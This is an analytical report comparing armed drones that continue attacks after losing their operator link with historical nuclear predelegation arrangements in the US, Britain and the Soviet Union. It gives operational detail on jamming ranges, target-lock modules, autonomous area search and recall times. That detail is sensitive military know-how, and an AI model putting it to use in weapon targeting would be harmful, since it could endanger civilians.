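# Uncrewed weapons that keep attacking after losing their operator link, compared with nuclear predelegation

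## What a weapon can do when it loses contact with its operator

Uncrewed weapons are drones, boats and ground vehicles that carry explosives or guns and have nobody aboard. People usually steer or supervise them through an operator link, a radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the weapon and sends pictures or data back. Links often fail in war, and when one does, the weapon does whatever its makers or crew programmed it to do. Most civilian drones fly home or land. Some weapons continue the attack, and Ukraine is using more and more of these, according to an analyst with the country's 413th unmanned systems regiment in the Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026).

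When an uncrewed weapon attacks after losing contact with its operator, it relies on permission that somebody gave before the link failed. Armed forces have given people such permission before. Some American nuclear commanders, for example, once had authority to fire if they could not reach the president. Whether the same practice can be applied to machines, and who is responsible for the result, depends first on which functions the weapon loses when the link fails and what its software does next.

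### What the link carries and how it fails

An uplink carries the operator's commands to the aircraft, and a downlink returns live video and telemetry, meaning data on the aircraft's position and condition. The US aviation regulator defines a lost link as the loss of the command and control link between aircraft and ground station, according to Pilot Institute, a drone-training school. CFI Notebook, another training site, counts a failure in either direction as a lost link. A weapon's operator who loses the downlink can still send an abort command but has no live video or telemetry on which to base it. If only the uplink fails, the operator may watch the whole attack without being able to stop it.

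Jamming covers a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot read it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews and on data to the end of 2024, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a weapon tends to lose its link in the last seconds of its approach. Larger sets with their own generators disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its pilots, as Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, acknowledged.

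Links can also fail without enemy action. A drone descending toward its target can lose radio contact when it drops behind a hill or a row of buildings. Trees can block the signal too. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov recalled in RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War* that soldiers used to travel forest roads safely because the forest blocked the drones' signal. Distance weakens a link, and damage or a hardware fault can end it. A drone that communicates through somebody else's network also depends on that network working. The manual of DroneUp, a delivery-drone company, lists cell tower failure among the possible causes of lost communications. A military drone on a commercial satellite service could similarly lose its link if the service failed or the provider switched it off.

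A link can also stay connected but be too poor to use. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds between drone and pilot. A truck at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has left.

The onboard software usually cannot distinguish between jamming, a hill blocking the signal and the operator's death, because in each case commands stop arriving.

### Losing satellite navigation is a different problem

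Most drones also depend on a second radio signal, from navigation satellites such as GPS, which an enemy can jam separately. If a drone loses only satellite navigation, its pilot can still steer by the camera picture, whereas a drone that loses only its operator link can work out its position but cannot receive commands. Manufacturers write separate procedures for the two failures. Under Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), the company's X10 drone returns to a safe location after losing its link, navigating by camera if there is no GPS. DroneUp's aircraft lands immediately if it loses the link and satellite navigation at once, because it can no longer hold its position.

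Long-range weapons can now also navigate by camera instead of satellite. Ukrainian military intelligence has documented a system named Susanin, which compares the ground below with stored reference images, on a recent version of Russia's Geran long-range attack drone, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. Murdoch (2026) reports the same development in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Ukraine's long-range drones use a similar method to cross a belt of Russian jamming that CSIS puts at 60 km wide.

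Image navigation guides a weapon to a place without any outside signal, but it does not select a target there. News coverage tends to confuse it with autonomous attack. Image navigation still affects how far anyone can trust a weapon to search for targets alone, because if the weapon is permitted to attack only within a certain area, that limit is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position.

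### The cable alternative

Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The thin fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies and carries both video and commands, according to *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), written for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned. Radio jamming does not affect the link, and hills, bunkers and tunnels no longer cut contact. Russia began using these drones in 2023, according to 404 Media (2026), and Ukraine soon copied them.

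The main drawback of the fibre-optic cable is its weight. UNITED24 Media lists cable lengths from 5 km up to 40 or 50 km, and a longer cable needs a bigger reel, which leaves less capacity for the warhead. The trailing fibre also drags on the drones, so they fly more slowly and need specially trained pilots. A propeller or a turn around a tree or building can cut the line. Braszko found tangling less of a problem than people had expected, even in forests, whereas RFE/RL reports lines that tangle and catch. When several fibres from one starting point glint in the sun, they also give away the crew's position. 404 Media reports that rising cable prices have made the method much less cost-effective in 2026 than it was three years earlier.

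Even so, the cable keeps a person in control up to the moment of impact, so jamming alone doesn't force an army to let software control the last part of an attack, at least within 50 km. Beyond that range a cable doesn't help, and a drone whose cable snaps loses contact with its operator.

### Fallback modes, from least to most left to the machine

A fallback mode is what a weapon's makers or crew have programmed it to do if it loses its link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* points out that civil drone manufacturers and operators use different lost-link procedures, which makes a drone's flight hard for air traffic controllers to predict. The fallback modes of weapons vary even more than these civil procedures.

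| Fallback mode | What people settle beforehand | What the software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Return or land | The landing place | Fly there safely |
| 2. Circle and wait | The holding place and a time limit | Stay airborne and listen for the link |
| 3. Self-destruct | The condition, and where debris may fall | End the flight |
| 4. Fly to fixed coordinates | The place to hit | Navigate |
| 5. Finish an attack on a locked target | The particular object | Track it and steer into it |
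| 6. Reacquire a target after the lock breaks | The object as the camera last showed it | Judge which object now in view is the same one |
| 7. Search an area for any target of a given type | The type, the area and the time | Find, classify and pick |

The first three modes give up the attack, at least temporarily, and an enemy can exploit that. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer with the call sign "Secret" told The Kyiv Independent that some Russian drones, when jammed, turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The drone retreats when his unit switches the jammer on and advances again when the unit switches it off, and it can repeat this until it runs out of fuel. The later modes are attractive because jamming can interrupt an attack in any of the first three.

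Cruise missiles have long flown to fixed coordinates. CSIS describes Ukrainian long-range drones that follow planned routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. Planners choose the place, and the weapon strikes whatever is there when it arrives. The VGI-9, a Ukrainian guidance kit for FPV drones (small drones that a pilot flies using the view from the drone's camera), has a more limited "cruise control" function. It holds altitude, speed and direction so that the drone can cross a jammed zone and the pilot can look for a target again on the far side.

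Mode 5 depends on a target lock, in which onboard software tracks an object that a person has marked in the camera picture. When the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square closed around the truck, then one algorithm tracked the truck while another flew the drone. This onboard steering over the last stretch is called terminal guidance, and once it has begun, losing the link makes little difference. Some Gerans work the same way, according to The Kyiv Independent.

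A drone loses its lock on a vehicle when the vehicle passes under trees or into smoke. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of expert opinion by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes automatic reacquisition as one remedy. One expert in the survey goes further and describes mode 7, in which the operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone searches for and identifies the target on its own after the link is lost. He warns that during a 200 km flight on its own, a system error could turn the drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

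### Completing a choice and making a new one

The most important step in this list is between modes 5 and 7. With a target lock, a person has looked at a particular truck and decided to destroy it, and the software carries out that decision. The software can drift onto the wrong part of the picture, and the facts can change on the way, if children walk up to the truck or the driver climbs out with his hands raised. Even then, a person chose that truck. With an area search, people choose a category of target and a zone, and the software picks a particular truck that nobody has looked at. Identifying a particular object or group as the one to attack is called target selection, and US policy draws the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons roughly where the software takes over that task.

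When a weapon completes an attack on a target its operator chose, the attack goes wrong if something has changed since the operator last saw the target, so the time since then is a fair measure of the risk. CSIS gives an average lock distance of about 1 km in combat, which a drone at 100 km/h covers in 36 seconds. An area search, by contrast, can go wrong in the first second if the weapon finds an object that matches its stored description but that its user never meant to attack.

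Reacquiring a lost target can be hard to distinguish from choosing a new one. Suppose the marked truck drives into a wood and a similar truck drives out. If the software follows the second truck, it has made a new choice, even if the manual calls this reacquisition. The risk of such a switch is negligible when the truck passes behind a bush for half a second on an empty road, but reacquiring it after a minute in a column of identical vehicles is close to a search. A manufacturer's statement that its drone "only attacks targets the operator selected" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how long the software may keep looking and how close a match it needs.

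### Weapons that never had a link

These capabilities have precedents. Homing torpedoes of the Second World War steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers, and the crews that fired them could not call them back. According to CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, the US military later fielded systems that could carry out every step of an engagement autonomously.

The closest predecessor of today's drones is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an explosive drone that can wait or search over an area before it dives on a target) from the 1980s. According to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), the Harpy flies to a preset area and searches for radar signals on frequencies its users have specified. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source without immediate supervision. If the radar shuts down, it breaks off and resumes circling.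 A later version can attack a secondary target, or ditch in a designated area, if it fails to find the first. Brookings gives the Harpy's endurance as two and a half hours of searching, while Watts and Bode's catalogue gives nine hours of flight.

The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises the Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). IAI's product page adds that users can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. But sales material is weak evidence of how armed forces use a weapon, and Bode and Watts note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) that it remains unclear whether any have ever used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

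The recent changes, then, are in targets and price. A radar that emits on an air-defence frequency is very probably military equipment, though mistakes still happen. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American pilot mistook a B-52's tail-gun radar for an Iraqi gun site and hit the bomber with an anti-radar missile. Targets identified by camera can be defined much more loosely. The Ukrainian kit ZIR, which CSIS examined, can recognise tanks, artillery, infantry, minivans and civilian cars. ICRC (2023), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, describes the same widening in loitering munitions, from radars to many kinds of object and to people, including in populated areas. The Fourth Law's module costs around $50 to $100, including the camera and computer.

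A drone with a fallback mode also differs from a homing torpedo in that its crew controls it until the link fails, and may not know at launch whether that will happen. Whoever fired the torpedo knew from the start that it could not be recalled.

### Six questions about advance permission

In predelegation, a superior authorizes a subordinate in advance to use force if a stated condition arises. The term can also be extended to a machine that is set to attack if it loses the link to its operator.

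The extension is a loose one, and six questions show where it holds and where it doesn't.

1. Who gives the authority? Burak Oktenli, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, insists that a weapon never possesses legal authority, which stays with commanders and operators. What the weapon has is a "permission state", the set of actions its software may execute without fresh human input. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes written "advance control directives" to keep responsibility with the people who authorise those actions. Where nobody writes such a thing, the effective author may be an engineer who chose a default setting.

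2. What triggers it? The Soviet Perimeter system, as War on the Rocks describes it, paired a broken communications link with signs of a nuclear attack. For a drone the broken link may be enough, and the enemy can produce that at will. Oktenli wants permissions to shrink at once when the link or the sensors degrade, and to return only on persistent evidence, independent confirmation or new operator input. Otherwise an enemy could use bursts of jamming to influence when the weapon may fire. The obvious objection is that an enemy who knows this will jam all the time and be safe. He answers that a weapon can lose permission to engage and still navigate, keep track of a target or return, and that some target types could remain open to attack if several independent sensors agree.

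3. Which targets does it cover? The answer may be one marked truck, one set of coordinates, or everything that resembles a truck.

4. For how long, and over what area? A locked FPV drone may act alone for half a minute, a Harpy for hours. Bode and Watts urge states to set limits on both duration and area for weapons of this type, and to keep them out of populated places when they function autonomously.

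5. Can anyone recall it? Recall is a person's ability to cancel an attack after launch. Makers of most loitering munitions advertise an abort function, Bode and Watts found in a survey of 24 models, but the command travels over the operator link. The event that brings the advance permission into force is thus the same event that takes recall away. A timer or a boundary on the map can end an attack, but neither can respond to news.

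6. What record remains? With a fibre-optic cable the crew has clear video up to the strike. Braszko contrasts this with radio footage that ends in grainy interference. If a drone goes on alone after that point, the crew's recording stops before the part an investigator would most want to see, and any data stored on board has to survive the explosion.

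## Advance authority to fire nuclear weapons if the president could not be reached

In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorized a few American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach him. This is the best-documented case of predelegation. The National Security Archive, a private research centre at George Washington University, spent years appealing for the release of the files. Censors still withhold parts of them, but the rest covers who held the authority, what had to happen before anyone could use it, and why some officials who inherited it thought it dangerous.

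### From air defence to retaliation

The practice started after a panel of scientists led by James Killian, the president of MIT, concluded in February 1955 that a Soviet bomber attack would leave too little time to ask the US president for permission. The panel recommended giving air-defence forces "advance authority" to fire nuclear warheads at the bombers, and Eisenhower agreed in April 1956. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), General Earle Partridge of the Continental Air Defense Command told a magazine in 1957 that his forces did not have to consult anybody if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He added that they would probably be on the phone to people when the weapon went off. The authority therefore covered cases where the link to Washington worked but the president could not respond in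 time.

Loss of communications became a reason for advance authority when Eisenhower approved a broader authorization on 22 May 1957. A week earlier, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) had advised the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to accept advance authority for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, James Lay, later listed what the authorization covered. Commanders could use nuclear weapons to defend US territory against attack by air or sea and to defend American forces abroad against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The authorization also provided for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It would take effect only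 after the Pentagon had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them.

That took two and a half years, during which Eisenhower kept questioning the drafts. An August 1958 draft let commanders fire on every part of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet territory. Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons such a defence could amount to retaliation. By December the drafters had ruled out pursuit into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself had been attacked.

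The *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that Eisenhower still had doubts. He asked what a commander would do if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and whether the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. Eisenhower also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. He said there was an "infinite variety of conditions". Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, replied that the paper contained only principles and that each commander would get separate instructions, which the president would approve himself.

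### Who held the authority, and on what conditions

Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959. William Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command among the commanders who held them. At a 1958 meeting, Eisenhower had insisted that only six or seven top commanders read the instructions and that each certify he had shown them to nobody else. He also wanted the deputy defense secretary to meet the commanders in person to make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the text.

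The version for Strategic Air Command survives, with gaps, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the authority as an emergency measure, needed because an attack may disrupt communications. A commander could use it only when there was clearly no time or opportunity for a decision by the president or whoever was acting in his place. Retaliation also required confirmation, through prescribed procedures, that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, and contact with the president had to be impossible. Each commander had to make sure he was not acting on an accident or misinformation. The authority lapsed as soon as he could communicate with the president again.

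"Attack" meant a major assault, nuclear or conventional, that threatened the United States or large American forces. In Burr's example, if Warsaw Pact troops had been overwhelming American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

*Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, in the online document collection The President and the Bomb, describes an earlier draft that limited any use to the necessary number and size of weapons and to necessary military targets. It also required an immediate report to the president afterwards. According to later releases from the National Security Archive, commanders had the most freedom against bombers in the upper atmosphere and submarines on the high seas, because Eisenhower considered nuclear explosions far from civilians "a very much less serious matter". If Soviet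 forces attacked American troops overseas, the commander had to make every effort to consult the president that was compatible with his command's survival.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

Ten days into John F. Kennedy's presidency, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him about these arrangements. A subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action, Bundy wrote, could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

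During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy feared that a limited Soviet reprisal in Turkey might set off a nuclear response, and he wanted the Joint Chiefs to send a new, more restrictive order. On tapes quoted by History News Network, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze reports that the Chiefs objected because a new order would compromise their standing instructions. Nitze then tells Kennedy that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO would require immediate execution of the European Defense Plan, meaning nuclear war, but also that nothing could go ahead without a presidential order. Kennedy was in full contact with his advisers and still could not get a simple account of what his forces already had permission to do.

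Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". Fourteen months later he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated predelegation instructions. Johnson did so, on the understanding that they were basically what Eisenhower had signed. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* describes four emergency situations. In two of them, air defence and action against an imminent missile attack from the sea, commanders could act without contacting the president. During the election campaign in autumn 1964, Johnson denied that any advance authority existed, and he did not correct himself when Bundy advised him to make a statement.

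The largest known change to the instructions, by then codenamed Furtherance, came in October 1968. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson that if an attack left the president dead or missing, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) points out that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Clifford's revision allowed a limited response against one country and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous," and the military chiefs present agreed. Johnson approved the change the next day.

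Bundy had feared that a commander would use his own judgment. Rostow was alarmed that the orders of 1968 left too little room for judgment, so an obedient commander could have destroyed a country that had not attacked anyone. Both worries apply to a weapon's software, which may do something its makers did not expect or may follow a bad setting exactly.

It is unclear how much predelegation remains. The Brookings analyst Bruce Blair found that it continued at least into the late 1980s, and later said that President Clinton rolled it back around 1993. In 1998, unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). According to an opening statement at a 2017 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, no general, admiral or defense secretary can order nuclear use. One alternative to predelegation is to ensure that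 there is always a president. A 2017 Strategic Command email, described in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026), bases authority over nuclear weapons on the statutes that determine who may exercise the president's powers.

### Always and never

The argument for advance authority is that if only one person can order retaliation, an enemy can try to prevent it by killing that person or cutting communications with the forces. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair, who had served as a missile launch officer, argued that American planners had paid too much attention to counting missiles and too little to the headquarters and communications needed to order their use. These were easier to destroy than the missiles. Advance authority reduces the gain from attacking them, because the forces can still retaliate when they cannot reach Washington.

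Delegating this authority in advance raises the risk that somebody fires by mistake or without permission. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when properly ordered and never to be used otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Many measures that help with one make the other harder. A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters prevents unauthorized use, but it also prevents retaliation if headquarters has been destroyed. Officers who already had the authority and the means to fire could still retaliate. Feaver distinguishes assertive control, in which civilians keep the means of use themselves, from delegative control, in which they rely on officers to follow the rules.

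In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair added that delegation becomes more dangerous when forces are on high alert. An officer then has minutes to work out whether a silent line means a destroyed capital or a broken cable. If the forces could survive an attack and wait, he would have time to find out. This seems to me the most useful part of Blair's work for lost-link weapons, because the time left after contact fails determines how much checking is possible.

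### Letters of last resort and Perimeter

Britain deals with the same problem by letter. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and the letters are kept in safes on board. A commander opens his letter only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options have included retaliating, holding fire, joining an allied navy and leaving the choice to the commander. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so nobody outside knows what any prime minister chose. A letter may therefore give the commander a decision to carry out or leave the decision to him.

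The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, used more machinery. The fullest public account is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system. In a crisis, the leadership could activate Perimeter in advance. If sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions and the system found that contact with the leadership was lost, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the remaining missiles.

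Perimeter, the most automated known system of this kind, still relied on officers in a bunker to launch after the link to the leadership was broken, although popular accounts often describe it as a machine that would have started a nuclear war alone. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it, which suggests the human step was deliberate. It is less clear how much freedom the officers had. They may have been there to judge the situation, or to work through a checklist and press the button. Russia has not published the operating rules, so the evidence consists largely of recollections by people who worked on the system.

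### What carries over to a weapon with a lost link

A lost connection is the trigger in both cases, but American commanders could fire nuclear weapons only if there was also an attack. For a drone, the lost connection may be enough. Defenders of such drones can answer that the crew met the second condition by launching the drone at an enemy during a war. That argument is good if the drone has already locked onto a target, but weak if it is searching an area for one.

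The argument about what the enemy gains applies better to drones. Jamming does less to protect a vehicle if the drone can still hit it, just as a strike on Washington achieves less if commanders in Omaha can still retaliate. Drones even have an advantage as a deterrent, because a jammer crew can see that they keep coming, whereas Eisenhower kept his instructions so secret that they could deter the Soviet Union only to the extent that its leaders guessed at them.

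If deterrence succeeds, nobody ever uses predelegated nuclear authority. By contrast, armies use advance permission for drones whenever the enemy jams the operator link, and the enemy has good reason to keep jamming as long as it stops some of the drones. Advance permission, which nuclear planners reserved for an extreme emergency, can therefore become a setting that drone crews use every week.

Predelegated nuclear strikes and attacks by uncrewed weapons also become impossible to recall at different points. When a commander lost contact with the president, the president could no longer stop him, but he could still decide not to fire. Under a procedure called positive control, Strategic Air Command's bomber crews turned back at a set point unless they received an explicit order to continue. A lost link therefore sent the aircraft home, as it does with most civilian drones today. Missiles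 could not be called back after launch, as the National Security Archive notes. A drone that loses its link in the middle of an attack cannot be called back either, and it will continue unless something triggers its software to break off.

The biggest difference is discretion. Eisenhower could not write a rule for every situation, such as a torpedoed carrier, so he relied on officers who understood what he wanted. A general who received a warning of attack could notice that the political situation was calm, telephone another base or wait. A drone can check only what its designers gave it the means to check, so it is worse than a general at detecting that its instructions no longer make sense. But Bundy's warning was about discretion, and narrow software is safer in that respect because a drone that can steer only into one marked truck cannot decide to start a wider war.

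The two cases also differ in numbers, though less clearly than it first appears. Six or seven people were to read Eisenhower's instructions, but the 1957 authorization let authority pass down to commanders of individual armies, fleets and air forces where necessary. Eisenhower resisted passing it that far without his specific approval. In 1968 the Pentagon also arranged for top commanders' authority to pass to others if they were unavailable. Nuclear air defence involved thousands of weapons, as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961. Permission to fire at any hostile aircraft over a defined area is also more like a drone's area search than like retaliation against Moscow.

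Still, there are far more drones than commanders with advance authority. Suppose, for illustration, that a commander or drone with advance permission wrongly determines once in a thousand times that the conditions for an attack are met. If seven commanders each make that judgment once in a crisis, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.7%. At the same error rate, ten thousand drone flights would produce about ten wrongful attacks.

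An attack by a drone that has lost its operator link might kill a few people, while one nuclear mistake could have killed millions. That makes advance permission much easier to justify for a drone, but it also makes careful supervision less likely. A president read drafts of the nuclear instructions line by line for two years, and no head of government will review the settings of a $500 drone that closely.

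### Whether a machine can receive authority

Comparing uncrewed weapons with nuclear predelegation may misuse the word "delegate". Delegating authority means giving it to somebody who can accept it, refuse it, misuse it and answer for the result. American law treats nuclear authority this way. According to a legal summary in The President and the Bomb's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the president may delegate it to "subordinate officers" virtually without limitation. On this view, a drone receives no authority because it is not an officer. It only carries out its launcher's decision, as a missile does after somebody turns the key. Calling this "predelegation" would then wrongly suggest a second decision-maker whom people could later blame.

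The objection succeeds for a locked target, because the pilot has already chosen what to hit. Calling this predelegation adds little and may excuse the pilot.

If nobody chose a specific target at launch, the decision to launch does not settle what the weapon will hit. For example, a crew might send a drone to search ten square kilometres for military trucks. If the drone loses contact and then finds one truck by a bridge and another behind a school, it selects which to hit without a person making that choice.

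In an area search, the crew describes the targets, but the software judges whether each object fits the description. A defender of the objection can say that the crew chose every truck in the area by describing them, much as a minelayer accepts whichever vehicle drives over the mine, but this overlooks the judgment needed to apply a description. Lay's analysis of the 1958 nuclear draft shows why that judgment matters. The draft gave an attempt by one submerged submarine to enter a major American port as an example of an attack. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern conflict, it might belong to a local country instead. Even with a carefully written rule, somebody had to judge whether what he faced fitted it, and Eisenhower had delegated that judgment to a commander.

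A machine can take over applying a description without receiving any authority, and "predelegation" is accurate for machines only in that sense. There is usually also a human delegate. If a brigade commander lets drone crews switch on area search whenever they expect jamming, he has given them advance authority to start attacks on targets that neither he nor they will see. Unlike the software, the crews can ask questions, refuse up to the moment of launch, and answer for what they did.

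## Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on a target the pilot has chosen

A Ukrainian drone pilot who marks a target on a screen gives the narrowest advance permission in regular use. Ukrainian crews adopted this feature, called target lock, mainly because Russian jammers cut so many drones off from their pilots on the final approach. Target lock went from experiment to fairly ordinary equipment in about two years. Many of the figures on how well it works come from the companies that sell it.

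### One attack, from search to impact

The Telegram channel NIP Tysk published video from a Ukrainian FPV drone, which Russian forces had reportedly intercepted. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the recording by timestamp, following an analysis by the outlet Defense Express. Early on, the warning RXLOSS appears several times, meaning the drone has lost the operator's signal. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm a target. By 1:02, the word "Aim" on the screen has changed to "Attacking", and the drone has locked on and steers itself from then on.

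The pilot therefore had about six seconds between the prompt and the lock. The warnings that Euromaidan Press describes came before the lock, and the pilot got the signal back in time to choose a target, although the outlet presents the footage as a drone continuing its mission after losing its signal. If the link had failed permanently before the lock, there might have been no attack, because a person still has to fly the drone to a point from which it can lock on.

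CSIS describes how pilots use the VGI-9 guidance kit. Before each mission the crew enters a PIN, so that Russian troops who capture the drone cannot use its targeting function. The pilot searches by live video, with an enlarged picture in one corner of the screen, and can see signal-quality readings that fall as jamming gets stronger. Once the pilot confirms the target and switches on the lock, the drone starts its descent without further input. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone with one stick, for example toward thinner armour.

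NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in a field outside Kyiv. The drone carried no explosive. It was fitted with the TFL-1, a guidance module made by The Fourth Law that takes over for about the last 500 metres. The pilot flew the drone by hand, selected a car that an employee was driving, and saw a red flash when the drone locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

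In all of these accounts, the software takes control when the pilot confirms the lock, without waiting for the link to fail. The pilot therefore gives the software permission to finish in every guided attack, even when nobody is jamming the link, whereas Eisenhower's instructions for retaliation applied only when commanders could not reach him.

### How long nobody can call the drone back

TechRadar gives a cruising speed of 60 to 100 km/h for one Ukrainian FPV drone. At 90 km/h, a drone covers 25 metres a second. If the link fails just as the pilot locks onto a parked truck 500 metres away, nobody can recall the drone during the 20 seconds it takes to reach the truck. If the truck is 2 km away, the drone takes 80 seconds.

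The time changes a lot if the truck is moving, because a drone chasing a vehicle closes the gap slowly. The table assumes a drone flying at 25 metres a second, a truck moving at 60 km/h and a link that fails at the moment the drone locks on.

| Distance at lock | Truck parked | Truck driving away | Truck driving toward the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 12 seconds |
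| 1 km | 40 seconds | 2 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 2 km | 80 seconds | 4 minutes | 48 seconds |

In four minutes the truck drives 4 km, which can take it from an empty road into a town.

These times are upper limits, because the link often survives for part of the approach. If a portable jammer covers 300 metres around a parked vehicle, the drone loses contact for only the last 12 seconds, whether the pilot locked on from 500 metres or 2 km. Locking on early then doesn't reduce the pilot's ability to recall the drone, as long as the pilot keeps watching the picture and has a way to break off the attack. The full times apply when jamming covers a wide area or when the drone drops behind a hill soon after the lock.

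### How many drones have it

The Fourth Law first disclosed the TFL-1 in July 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, reports that the company says it designed the module to be produced in the hundreds of thousands a month, at a price low enough for every FPV drone. That figure is a claimed capacity, not a count of modules delivered. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* quotes Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th Brigade, as saying that his pilots had used the module since March 2025 and found it effective. He gives no hit rate, and his statement appeared alongside the company's funding announcement.

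By November 2025, about 20 brigades were using the module and the defence ministry had certified it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские FPV-дроны получили ИИ-наведение*, which relays reporting by Le Monde. NPR reports that dozens of units were using it a year later.

The module adds little to the price of a drone. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that one standard model with the TFL-1 costs 18,500 hryvnias, or roughly $450, from the manufacturer. A version with thermal imaging for night attacks costs 48,000 hryvnias on Brave1 Market, the state platform where units order equipment, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

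The TFL-1 has many competitors. Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was among the most widely used targeting systems. ZIR's makers claim their kit locks on from 1 km and can operate by itself up to 3 km away. The manufacturing partner of another module, AURA AI, says it has been through combat testing with the 93rd Mechanized Brigade and the 3rd Assault Brigade (UA.News, *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*). Russia has the technology too. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that Russia introduced a form of target lock on its Lancet loitering munition in 2023, and that Russian developers announced serial production of a cheaper drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025.

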